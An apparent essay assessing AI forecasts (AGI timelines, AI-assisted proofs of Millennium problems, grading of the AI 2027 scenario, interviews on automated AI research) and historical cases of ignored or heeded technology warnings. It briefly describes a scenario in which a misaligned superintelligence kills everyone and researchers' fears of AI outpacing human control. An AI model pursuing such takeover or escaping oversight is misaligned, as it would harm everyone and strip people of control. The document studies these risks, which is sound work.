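The panel's long-range dates remain cautious. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expects that to happen in 2050 if it happens at all. The superforecasters' year is 2047. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Opinion about AI's importance is changing faster. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of experts who thought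 AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", on a par with electricity, rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and experts less so. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast fairly well. His own forecasts for the end of 2026 also turned out to be too low, although readers had accused him of falling for hype when he argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030.

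### The theorems of 2026

Forecasts about mathematics are unusually easy to compare with results, because forecasters had given dates for particular problems and a computer can check a proof. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions of which mathematicians had solved one. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public largely agreed.

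The doubters reasonably pointed out that a gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician for a whole career. Mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years, and some panellists thought AI would need an entirely new architecture to solve another. The optimists relied partly on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one, which others dismissed as corporate talk.

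OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Two of the problems had been solved within about fifteen months of the survey. Some of the low forecasts had allowed for the prize's rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication, so they were partly forecasts of what the prize committee would do.

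Forecasts on Metaculus were also too late. In November 2025, isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020) had a median forecast of September 2031 for the next solution, whether by a human or a machine, and gave only a 25% chance of one before October 2028. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), required an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Its median was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

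*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the central Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035 only days before the announcement of a proof, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the Metaculus estimate was in the 2040s as late as July. Mowshowitz acknowledges that many people on the site forget to update their forecasts, so their current opinion was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026. Claude did no better, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent and calling any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

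A few people had learned to be less sure of such forecasts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a dinner the evening before the announcement, where someone suggested to him that an AI proof must still be several years away. He replied that nobody should be certain of such things any more (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

One possible defence of the forecasters is that the hypothesis was easier than anyone had thought. Nate Soares, in a reply quoted by Häggström, accepts this but adds that radically better AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than people think. Forecasters can also overcorrect. In the week after the proof, traders' estimate of the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thought 5 per cent had been too low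 and the new price was an overreaction.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a rare detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion. An invented American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, a negotiated slowdown leads to a carefully managed future. In the other, the race continues and a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone. The linguist Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction", but it includes enough numbers for people to check it against events as time passes.

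In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the AI 2027 scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared how fast each quantity was moving with the pace in the scenario, and concluded that progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. They had expected a score of 85 per cent on a test of fixing software bugs by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of their figure, but its valuation was well behind. They had also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but judged the real gap to be two months at most.

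They were assessing their own predictions, but they did not use the most favourable score. A plain average of all 15 predictions gave 75 per cent, which they rejected because seven were about computing power and would have dominated the result. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data put the pace nearer 75 per cent. Johannes Haus, a consultant who did not work on the scenario, split it into 66 testable hypotheses and until late 2026 put the pace at about 70 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an assessment by *MIT Technology Review*.

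If the pace had stayed at 65 per cent, the explosion that the scenario places in 2027 would have come between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. That error is small compared with Simon's. But the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, which matters most for an explosion, was among the quantities furthest behind the scenario in February. In the scenario, AI nearly doubles the speed of research on algorithms by the end of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo had since decided that AI had helped less in early 2025 than they originally believed, which lowered the starting point of the whole curve. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This suggests that actual progress may have caught up with the scenario, though the two measures differ.

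Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has changed his mind about the date several times. By February 2026 his median for the full automation of coding had slipped to 2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) he moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November the AI Futures Project (2026) published another update, announcing in its title that the explosion looked likely in 2027 after all. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but an official who had planned around the project's dates since the spring of 2025 would have relaxed and then had to hurry again.

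### Money, jobs and politics

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a more mixed record. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the years ahead, and Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) compares it with what happened. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and he came close on the size of training runs. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and chatbots that shifted people's political views. Propaganda grew, but less than he had feared, and he has said he was probably wrong about persuasion. *AI 2027* had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

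Nardo argues that the people who forecast capabilities well mostly did so by extrapolating straight trend lines, and that nobody has such a line for how Democrats will come to think about AI or whether the US and China will negotiate. *MIT Technology Review* similarly found *AI 2027* stronger on key numbers than on how society would respond.

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities, but they have both overestimated and underestimated its effects. The 421 people who made forecasts for 2025 expected three times as much public concern as there was, but only about half the revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 forecast an intelligence explosion, overestimated revenue. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* puts AI companies' revenue in the spring of 2026 well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched.

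Famous people have tended to promise too much from AI too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions, and had settled five by August 2026. The only hit was the olympiad gold medal. Three of the four misses were predictions about people's jobs: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90 per cent of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Only 12 predictions, chosen for their prominence, are a poor sample of forecasts in general. The annual State of AI Report (2026) keeps a longer record of 69 predictions made a year ahead between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

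A gap between what AI can do and what people do with it would explain much of this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He was thinking of driverless cars, which have to gain acceptance in one city after another and meet each new set of regulations. If he is right, people who forecast capabilities correctly will tend to expect the social effects too early. Revenue doesn't fit this explanation, because customers' spending on AI evidently grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

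This unevenness matters for an intelligence explosion because an AI company doesn't need a city's permission to use its own models for its own research. Slow adoption elsewhere may therefore delay the visible effects on jobs and daily life much more than it delays the explosion itself. Someone waiting to see mass unemployment before taking the idea seriously could be watching the wrong indicator.

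Forecasters have made many predictions about AI's consequences, but most are not yet due. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has estimated AI's share of American electricity use and of new drug sales for 2027, 2030 and 2040. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the panel's answers about what rapid progress would bring, but nobody will be able to score that forecast in time for the result to help.

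AI may soon improve forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But he says nobody has yet shown that they can answer conditional questions well, meaning questions about what would follow if something else happened first. Most of what a government needs to know about an intelligence explosion is conditional in this way.

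### What the researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would amplify the other risks, and 17 worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

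Those proportions probably overstate concern in the field. Most of the 182 people invited never took part, and the team found some of its subjects by searching for papers that used phrases such as "intelligence explosion". It found ten more through personal connections or recommendations from interviewees. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

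They agreed on the first steps. Seventeen people described AI becoming very good at coding, then taking over parts of research, then running whole research cycles by itself. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. They disagreed about the obstacles. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can recognise one in advance. Eleven people mentioned the supply of computing power as a limit.

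Researchers also disagreed about whether outsiders would see any of this. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract reports a higher share, with 17 of 25 expecting such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

The two camps work in very different surroundings. Company researchers said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement, with their leaders' encouragement. An academic said that raising the subject at a university risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and the long history of broken promises about AI partly justifies it. Company staff have incentives too, because investors reward large claims, and people who already believe such claims are more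 likely to take the jobs.

One person who had worked at a leading company said the case for fast progress looked strong from inside because colleagues remembered objections from two and four years earlier that had turned out to be false. The scored forecasts mostly support that memory on capabilities, but they don't settle whether an intelligence explosion will follow. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions, which covered the near future, and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so that accuracy couldn't be used to identify the best forecasters of the next century.

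## When were the harms of a technology missed or ignored?

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published a paper on why people's actions often have unintended results. He gave five reasons. People may not know enough to predict the result, and finding out may take more time than they have. They may know enough but reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they never ask what else will follow. They may act because their values demand it, and treat the consequences as irrelevant. Finally, a public prediction may change what people do and so keep the predicted outcome from happening. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, which helped to spread the labour movement that kept it from coming true.

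Merton was explaining unexpected consequences, but a technology can also cause harm that someone predicted in a written warning to the people in charge of it. They may ignore the warning, or believe it and go ahead anyway. Better forecasting helps only when nobody foresaw the harm, so it matters how often that happens.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s car makers could not build more powerful engines because the petrol "knocked", or burned too violently, under high compression. In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. That October, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He thought lead dust would probably hang low over busy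 streets.

Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* uses government archives to trace what happened next. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chairman of the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied. He admitted that there were no experimental data, but was confident that the average street would have too little lead for anyone to detect. Sales began on 1 February 1923.

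General Motors later paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The bureau agreed to tell the press nothing during the tests, and by August 1924 it had given the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, the right to approve its papers before publication. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in letters to each other, in case the letters leaked.

Of the 49 men who worked with a lead petrol additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, five died and 35 fell seriously ill in late October 1924. Many of them hallucinated. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that it had found no danger to the public, but scientists at Harvard called its report inadequate.

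Cumming brought both sides to Washington on 20 May 1925. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) includes a calculation by Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had measured the carbon monoxide in New York's streets. He used the ratio of lead to carbon monoxide in exhaust to estimate that somebody who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead. He cited another scientist's estimate that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, warned that it was a slow, cumulative poison and that the probable danger would be extraordinarily widespread. She said that a company might control conditions inside a factory, but nobody could control the whole country. Frank Howard, who spoke later for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God"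 and said that the decision must rest on "not fears but facts".

Both sides wanted more research, but they disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Henderson thought the makers should have to show that leaded petrol was harmless before they sold it, while Howard thought nobody should stop them unless critics had shown it was harmful. Ethyl had already suspended sales voluntarily. The conference unanimously endorsed the suspension and asked for a committee of seven experts, paid for entirely from public funds. It could not have ordered anything stronger because, as Cumming explained at the start, no federal law let his service control such a substance even if it proved dangerous. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had that power if petrol had been a food.

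The committee had seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol. But it warned that slight traces of lead might cause chronic disease over a longer time, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Sales resumed, and the research never happened. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all studies of the additive for the next forty years.

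Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's main scientist, three times used comparison groups that were themselves contaminated with lead. At the 1925 conference he described putting leaded petrol on the skin of guinea pigs, and admitted that the untreated animals contained as much lead as the treated ones. He had kept them all in a room where the company stored returned cans of the additive. He had also compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with other men at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that a certain amount was natural and therefore harmless. Critics at the conference objected that the other men might have been exposed to the fumes too. He later looked for unexposed people in a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead there as well, and took this as confirmation of his view. The geochemist Clair Patterson successfully challenged him only in 1965, by showing that nobody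 Kehoe had studied was free of contamination. Patterson and his colleagues estimated that modern bodies contained about 600 times as much lead as pre-industrial ones.

Meanwhile Kehoe's view spread. A British committee took advice from him and from Cumming, who had become enthusiastic about the additive. In 1930 the committee found no risk, even to policemen directing traffic. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop criticising leaded petrol because it considered the fuel entirely safe. People also forgot the alternatives. Midgley had praised blends of alcohol and petrol in 1921, but by 1925 he and his superior were telling the public that only tetraethyl lead would work.

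American regulators ordered a reduction in 1973, 51 years after Clark's letter. They did so partly to protect health and partly because General Motors had decided to fit its cars with catalytic converters, and lead ruins the platinum in them. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002, and that the last sales, in Algeria, ended in July 2021. It cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

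People saw and reported the harm of leaded petrol, and some of those who approved it privately shared the worry. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote an unsigned editorial supporting its safety while he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week before the conference, he wrote to a colleague that he could "quite agree" with a scientist who wanted to keep lead out of the human body altogether, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". His case fits two of the causes Merton described, an immediate interest in Ethyl's money and a fixed value placed on progress.

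Some of the harm was also unknown at the time. Henderson correctly predicted that poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be almost universal before anyone noticed, but he mainly expected the kind of lead poisoning that specialists could diagnose. Much of the damage was to children's intelligence, at doses that caused no obvious symptoms, so seven months of examining grown men could not have revealed it. Herbert Needleman published his evidence of this damage in 1979, after measuring the lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children.

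### Asbestos

One of the first official warnings about asbestos came in 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Under a microscope its particles looked jagged, like broken glass. The following year a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a man of 33 who said he was the last survivor of ten people from the same workroom in an asbestos factory. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government committee that was deciding which industrial diseases should qualify for compensation. He added that factories had probably become less dusty since, and the committee left asbestos off its list. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among workers at one mill in Normandy.

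Leaving asbestos poisoning off the official list of diseases also caused harm. In the early 1920s Nellie Kershaw, who spun asbestos in Rochdale, became fatally ill, and her employer denied responsibility. It argued that nobody knew of any such disease, and cited the disease's absence from the list as proof, even though the government had not investigated.

In 1930 two government officials reported on 363 asbestos workers and found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them. They could have done a similar survey before the First World War. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report, but the rules applied to factories that made asbestos goods and did little for the shipyard workers and builders who cut and fitted them. The industry kept growing for decades. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving asbestos workers were about ten times as likely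 as other men to die of lung cancer. Five years later researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, including in people who had merely lived near a mine.

Britain banned the last kind of asbestos in 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, still kills more than 2,000 people a year there because it usually takes decades to appear.

Deane could not have known about the cancers, so she, like Henderson, was unaware of the full harm. But she had seen enough to justify the survey that came three decades later. Officials ignored her warning for most of that time. After 1931 they accepted it for one group of workers but tolerated the danger to the rest.

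### Antibiotic resistance

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that misuse could make the drug ineffective. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving bacteria become resistant, he passes them to his wife, and she dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works against them. There was already evidence that bacteria could resist the drug. In 1940, two of the scientists who turned penicillin into a medicine described a bacterial enzyme that destroys it, before their team had injected it into a patient.

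Resistance to penicillin spread almost at once. At a London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found it in 14 per cent of the staphylococcus strains she tested in 1946. By 1948 the figure was 59 per cent.

Britain acted on the danger Fleming had described. From 1947 the law required a prescription for penicillin. But in 1953 Parliament let farmers feed antibiotics to pigs and poultry without a prescription, because small doses made the animals grow faster. This exposed bacteria to the kind of weak, steady dose Fleming had warned about. In 1969 an official committee recommended that farmers stop using medically important drugs in this way. The European Union ended the use of all antibiotics for growth in 2006, and the United States ended it for medically important ones in 2017.

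Fleming was partly wrong about what causes resistance, and so about how to prevent it. He advised anyone who used penicillin to use enough. Researchers now attribute more resistance to the total quantity of antibiotics used, since even a patient who takes the full course breeds resistance among the harmless bacteria in his own body. The streptococcus that causes most bacterial sore throats has still not become resistant to penicillin, so the drug would probably have saved Mrs X.

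The people in charge of antibiotics saw this harm and accepted it, at first with some reason. Penicillin saved far more people than resistance killed, and any use of it would have produced some resistance. Companies also kept bringing out new antibiotics until the 1960s, so doctors could expect another drug to replace each one that failed. Expecting this to continue was Merton's second kind of mistake, because the supply of new types then dwindled. A study in *The Lancet* attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to drug-resistant bacteria. Feeding antibiotics to healthy pigs on farms is harder to defend, because it did not save any patient's life.

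### The armies of 1914

Ivan Bloch, a banker and railway financier from Warsaw, published six volumes on the future of war in 1898. He argued that soldiers with magazine rifles, smokeless powder and quick-firing artillery could kill anyone who crossed open ground towards them. Armies would therefore dig in. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle," he told an English interviewer. Neither side would be able to win a decisive battle, and the war would drag on until hunger, debt and revolution ended it. He concluded that a war between great powers would be suicide for all of them.

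Many people heard Jan Bloch's ideas about modern war. Tsar Nicholas II received him, he promoted his ideas at the Hague peace conference in 1899, and he lectured to British officers in London in 1901. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 soon supported his ideas, and observers from the European armies saw its trenches, barbed wire and machine guns for themselves.

They also saw Japanese infantry capture Russian positions despite terrible casualties. The historian Michael Howard has argued that European commanders understood very well how many men modern weapons would kill. They concluded that attacking troops needed higher morale, and that a nation had to be ready for the losses. Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the German general staff, shared Bloch's economic premise, and wrote in 1909 that long wars were impossible for countries that lived by trade and industry. But instead of inferring,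 as Bloch had, that these countries must not fight, he inferred that they must win quickly.

Helmuth von Moltke, who succeeded Schlieffen, told the Kaiser in 1905 that the next war would be a long struggle that would exhaust Germany even if it won. He still favoured war in 1914, because he thought that Russia was growing stronger and that waiting would make things worse. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August, less than three weeks after Germany declared war on France. By 1918 the war had killed more than nine million soldiers.

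Bloch expected economies to collapse sooner than they did, and he underestimated how long governments could keep fighting by borrowing and rationing. But revolutions did follow in Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. The commanders of 1914 knew about the danger and accepted it, partly because each of them feared what would happen if only his side held back.

### Counting the false alarms

The EU's European Environment Agency has published two large collections of histories like these. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the 2001 volume has 14 case studies, including asbestos and the use of antibiotics on farms. *Twelve late lessons*, that volume's closing chapter, explains that contributors had to establish when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did or failed to do. The second volume, from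 2013, added more cases, including leaded petrol.

The European Environment Agency judged that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. The agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes this judgment from the preface to the first volume.

Such collections of case studies show how officials treated true warnings, but not how often warnings are true. People remember Clark and Deane because they were right. If Cumming's office had received twenty equally alarming letters in 1922 and nineteen had been nonsense, his staff would look much less foolish.

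In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined how often governments had regulated a risk that was trivial or did not exist. They reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and accepted only four. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The others were a corn disease, the sweetener saccharin, and the effect of irradiated food on consumers. They judged that many of the remaining cases were real risks, or that the evidence was still unsettled.

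Critics, including Cambridge Network in a commentary on the report, objected to how Hansen and Tickner defined a false positive. The definition does make the number small, because it excludes alarms that had not led to regulation. A warning that every government ignored could not count as a false alarm, however wrong it was. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Failed predictions like this make officials sceptical, but his would not count unless a government had imposed rules because of it. Unsettled cases could also turn out to be false alarms later. Nobody knows how often warnings prove false, and four out of 88 is not that rate, because the 88 were a list of complaints.

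The selection also works in the other direction, because collections of disasters leave out successes such as the treaty that protected the ozone layer. When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look mistaken afterwards. Merton made this point about predictions that change what they predict.

Even if most warnings are false, that is a weak excuse in these cases. An agency cannot ban every product it is warned about, but it can often investigate the warnings, and these officials rejected investigations as well as bans. The Public Health Service turned down a year of experiments in 1922, and British officials took three decades to survey asbestos workers.

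### How far the warnings got

In all four cases, someone foresaw the danger early but missed some of the consequences. Henderson missed the main harm to children, Deane missed the cancers, Fleming missed the role of farms, and Bloch underestimated how long governments could endure. But a better forecast was hardly necessary, because each of them had described enough of the harm to justify action.

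The most common failure was accepting a warning but not acting on it in time. Hayhurst thought the case against lead was sound, the British government accepted in 1931 that asbestos dust scarred lungs, doctors watched antibiotic resistance spread through their own hospitals, and Moltke expected a ruinous war, but belief alone changed little. Disbelief mattered most at the beginning, when Midgley dismissed the danger of lead without any data and the committee of 1906 did not think that asbestos disease belonged on its list.

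Any harm that people could have prevented involves a failure to act, so it is more telling that many of the warnings had already persuaded people with influence. Those warnings still failed because action would have made somebody lose money or advantage immediately, while the victims were scattered, unborn or hypothetical. The people who gave the warnings also usually had to prove the harm, which for leaded petrol meant waiting until the harm had occurred.

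Lead and asbestos did their damage over decades, so even very late rules saved many lives. The generals of 1914 did not have decades to correct a mistake. They had sixteen years after Bloch's book to change their plans, but only about five weeks between the assassination in Sarajevo and the outbreak of a general war. An intelligence explosion would be fast, so people facing one would be closer to the generals' situation than to Cumming's.

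## When has an early warning led to action in time?

Some people who warned about a new technology got others to act early. People discussing AI often cite three cases: the physicists who tried to keep nuclear fission secret, the biologists who paused their own experiments with recombinant DNA, and the treaty that protected the ozone layer. In 2015 Katja Grace, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, investigated whether the first two deserved their reputation as successes.

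She also wanted to test the concern that efforts like early work on AI risk hardly ever succeed. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists the features such efforts share. The danger is new, the argument for it is complicated, and few eminent scientists are worried about it. The work has little use beyond addressing the danger, gives little feedback on whether it is succeeding, and starts at least fifteen years before the danger is expected.

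### A chain reaction and a secret patent

In September 1933 *The Times* reported a speech by Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, who said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* describes how Szilard, who had just fled Nazi Germany, thought about the report as he walked through London. It occurred to him that some element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. The number of neutrons would then double at each step, and after seventy doublings one neutron would have produced more than 10²¹ others. Szilard had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which describes atomic bombs, and he saw at once that his idea might lead to such a bomb.

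Rutherford was wrong about atomic power, but in 1933 he had the better evidence. Szilard knew of no element that could sustain a chain reaction, and nobody would discover fission for another five years. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines the patent Szilard filed in 1934. In its main example, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, some of them in bound pairs that nobody had observed. At best this would have released a little extra energy. Wellerstein concludes that a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the patent.

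Historians disagree about why Szilard took out the patent. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes it as an attempt to control how people used his work. Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly hoped to interest the British government. The War Office turned the patent down, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936 and kept it secret, after Szilard warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". MIRI's *New report*, which summarises Grace's findings, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

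In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists should share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Scholars now call a similar problem the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn a technology's effects only when it is no longer easy to change.

### How the secrecy plan failed

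Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he heard that uranium atoms could split. He asked Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to help keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a chain reaction because he thought it probably wouldn't happen, and Szilard wanted to take precautions in case it did.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French team. He explained the danger and said he would send a telegram if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. No telegram came for weeks, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Experiments at Columbia gave the same result. Szilard later recalled thinking that night that the world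 was "headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*.

After German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in mid-March, Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard and his friends then quickly recruited other physicists. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival team in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, drafted a letter asking his institute to do the same, although he doubted that the plan would work. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. By the end of the month, the plan needed little except French consent.

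Joliot's team discussed the proposal at length and refused, cabling that it was "very reasonable but comes too late". Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science. If somebody else published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. He could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to such a pact, especially since the request came from two refugees rather than from Fermi or Bohr. An American news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington team had already announced the French discovery.

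A paper published on 22 April estimated that each split nucleus releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction. Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and a week after the paper appeared, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

The French refusal wrecked the plan, because the other teams saw no point in hiding what the French had published. Even if the French had agreed, the plan would probably only have delayed the spread of the knowledge. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another after learning about fission.

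Secrecy worked better after the war started. In 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for building a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the Columbia group eventually persuaded him to agree. German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton not to publish a paper on the element later named plutonium. Turner hadn't realised that the paper described the easiest route to a bomb. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to vet American papers on fission, with no help from the government.

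Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet scientists did publish accurate measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

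### The letter to Roosevelt

While trying to slow nuclear research in Germany, Szilard was also trying to speed it up in America. He persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter, dated 2 August 1939, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Hargittai writes that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian doubts that the letter changed the timetable much. Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee to pay for experiments, and Wellerstein suspects that another part of the government would soon have done the same.

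The decisive push came from Britain, where a committee concluded in 1941 that the United States could build a bomb without enormous difficulty. The chairman of the American committee received the report but did not show it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, went to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and won over influential Americans. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

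Ord gives Szilard more credit, saying that he did more than anyone to get the American government involved, but agrees that the first committee was slow and badly run. Grace is closer to Wellerstein, concluding that the letter alerted Roosevelt but that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. A head of state can therefore receive a warning, believe it and act on it, and the warning can still have little effect for two years.

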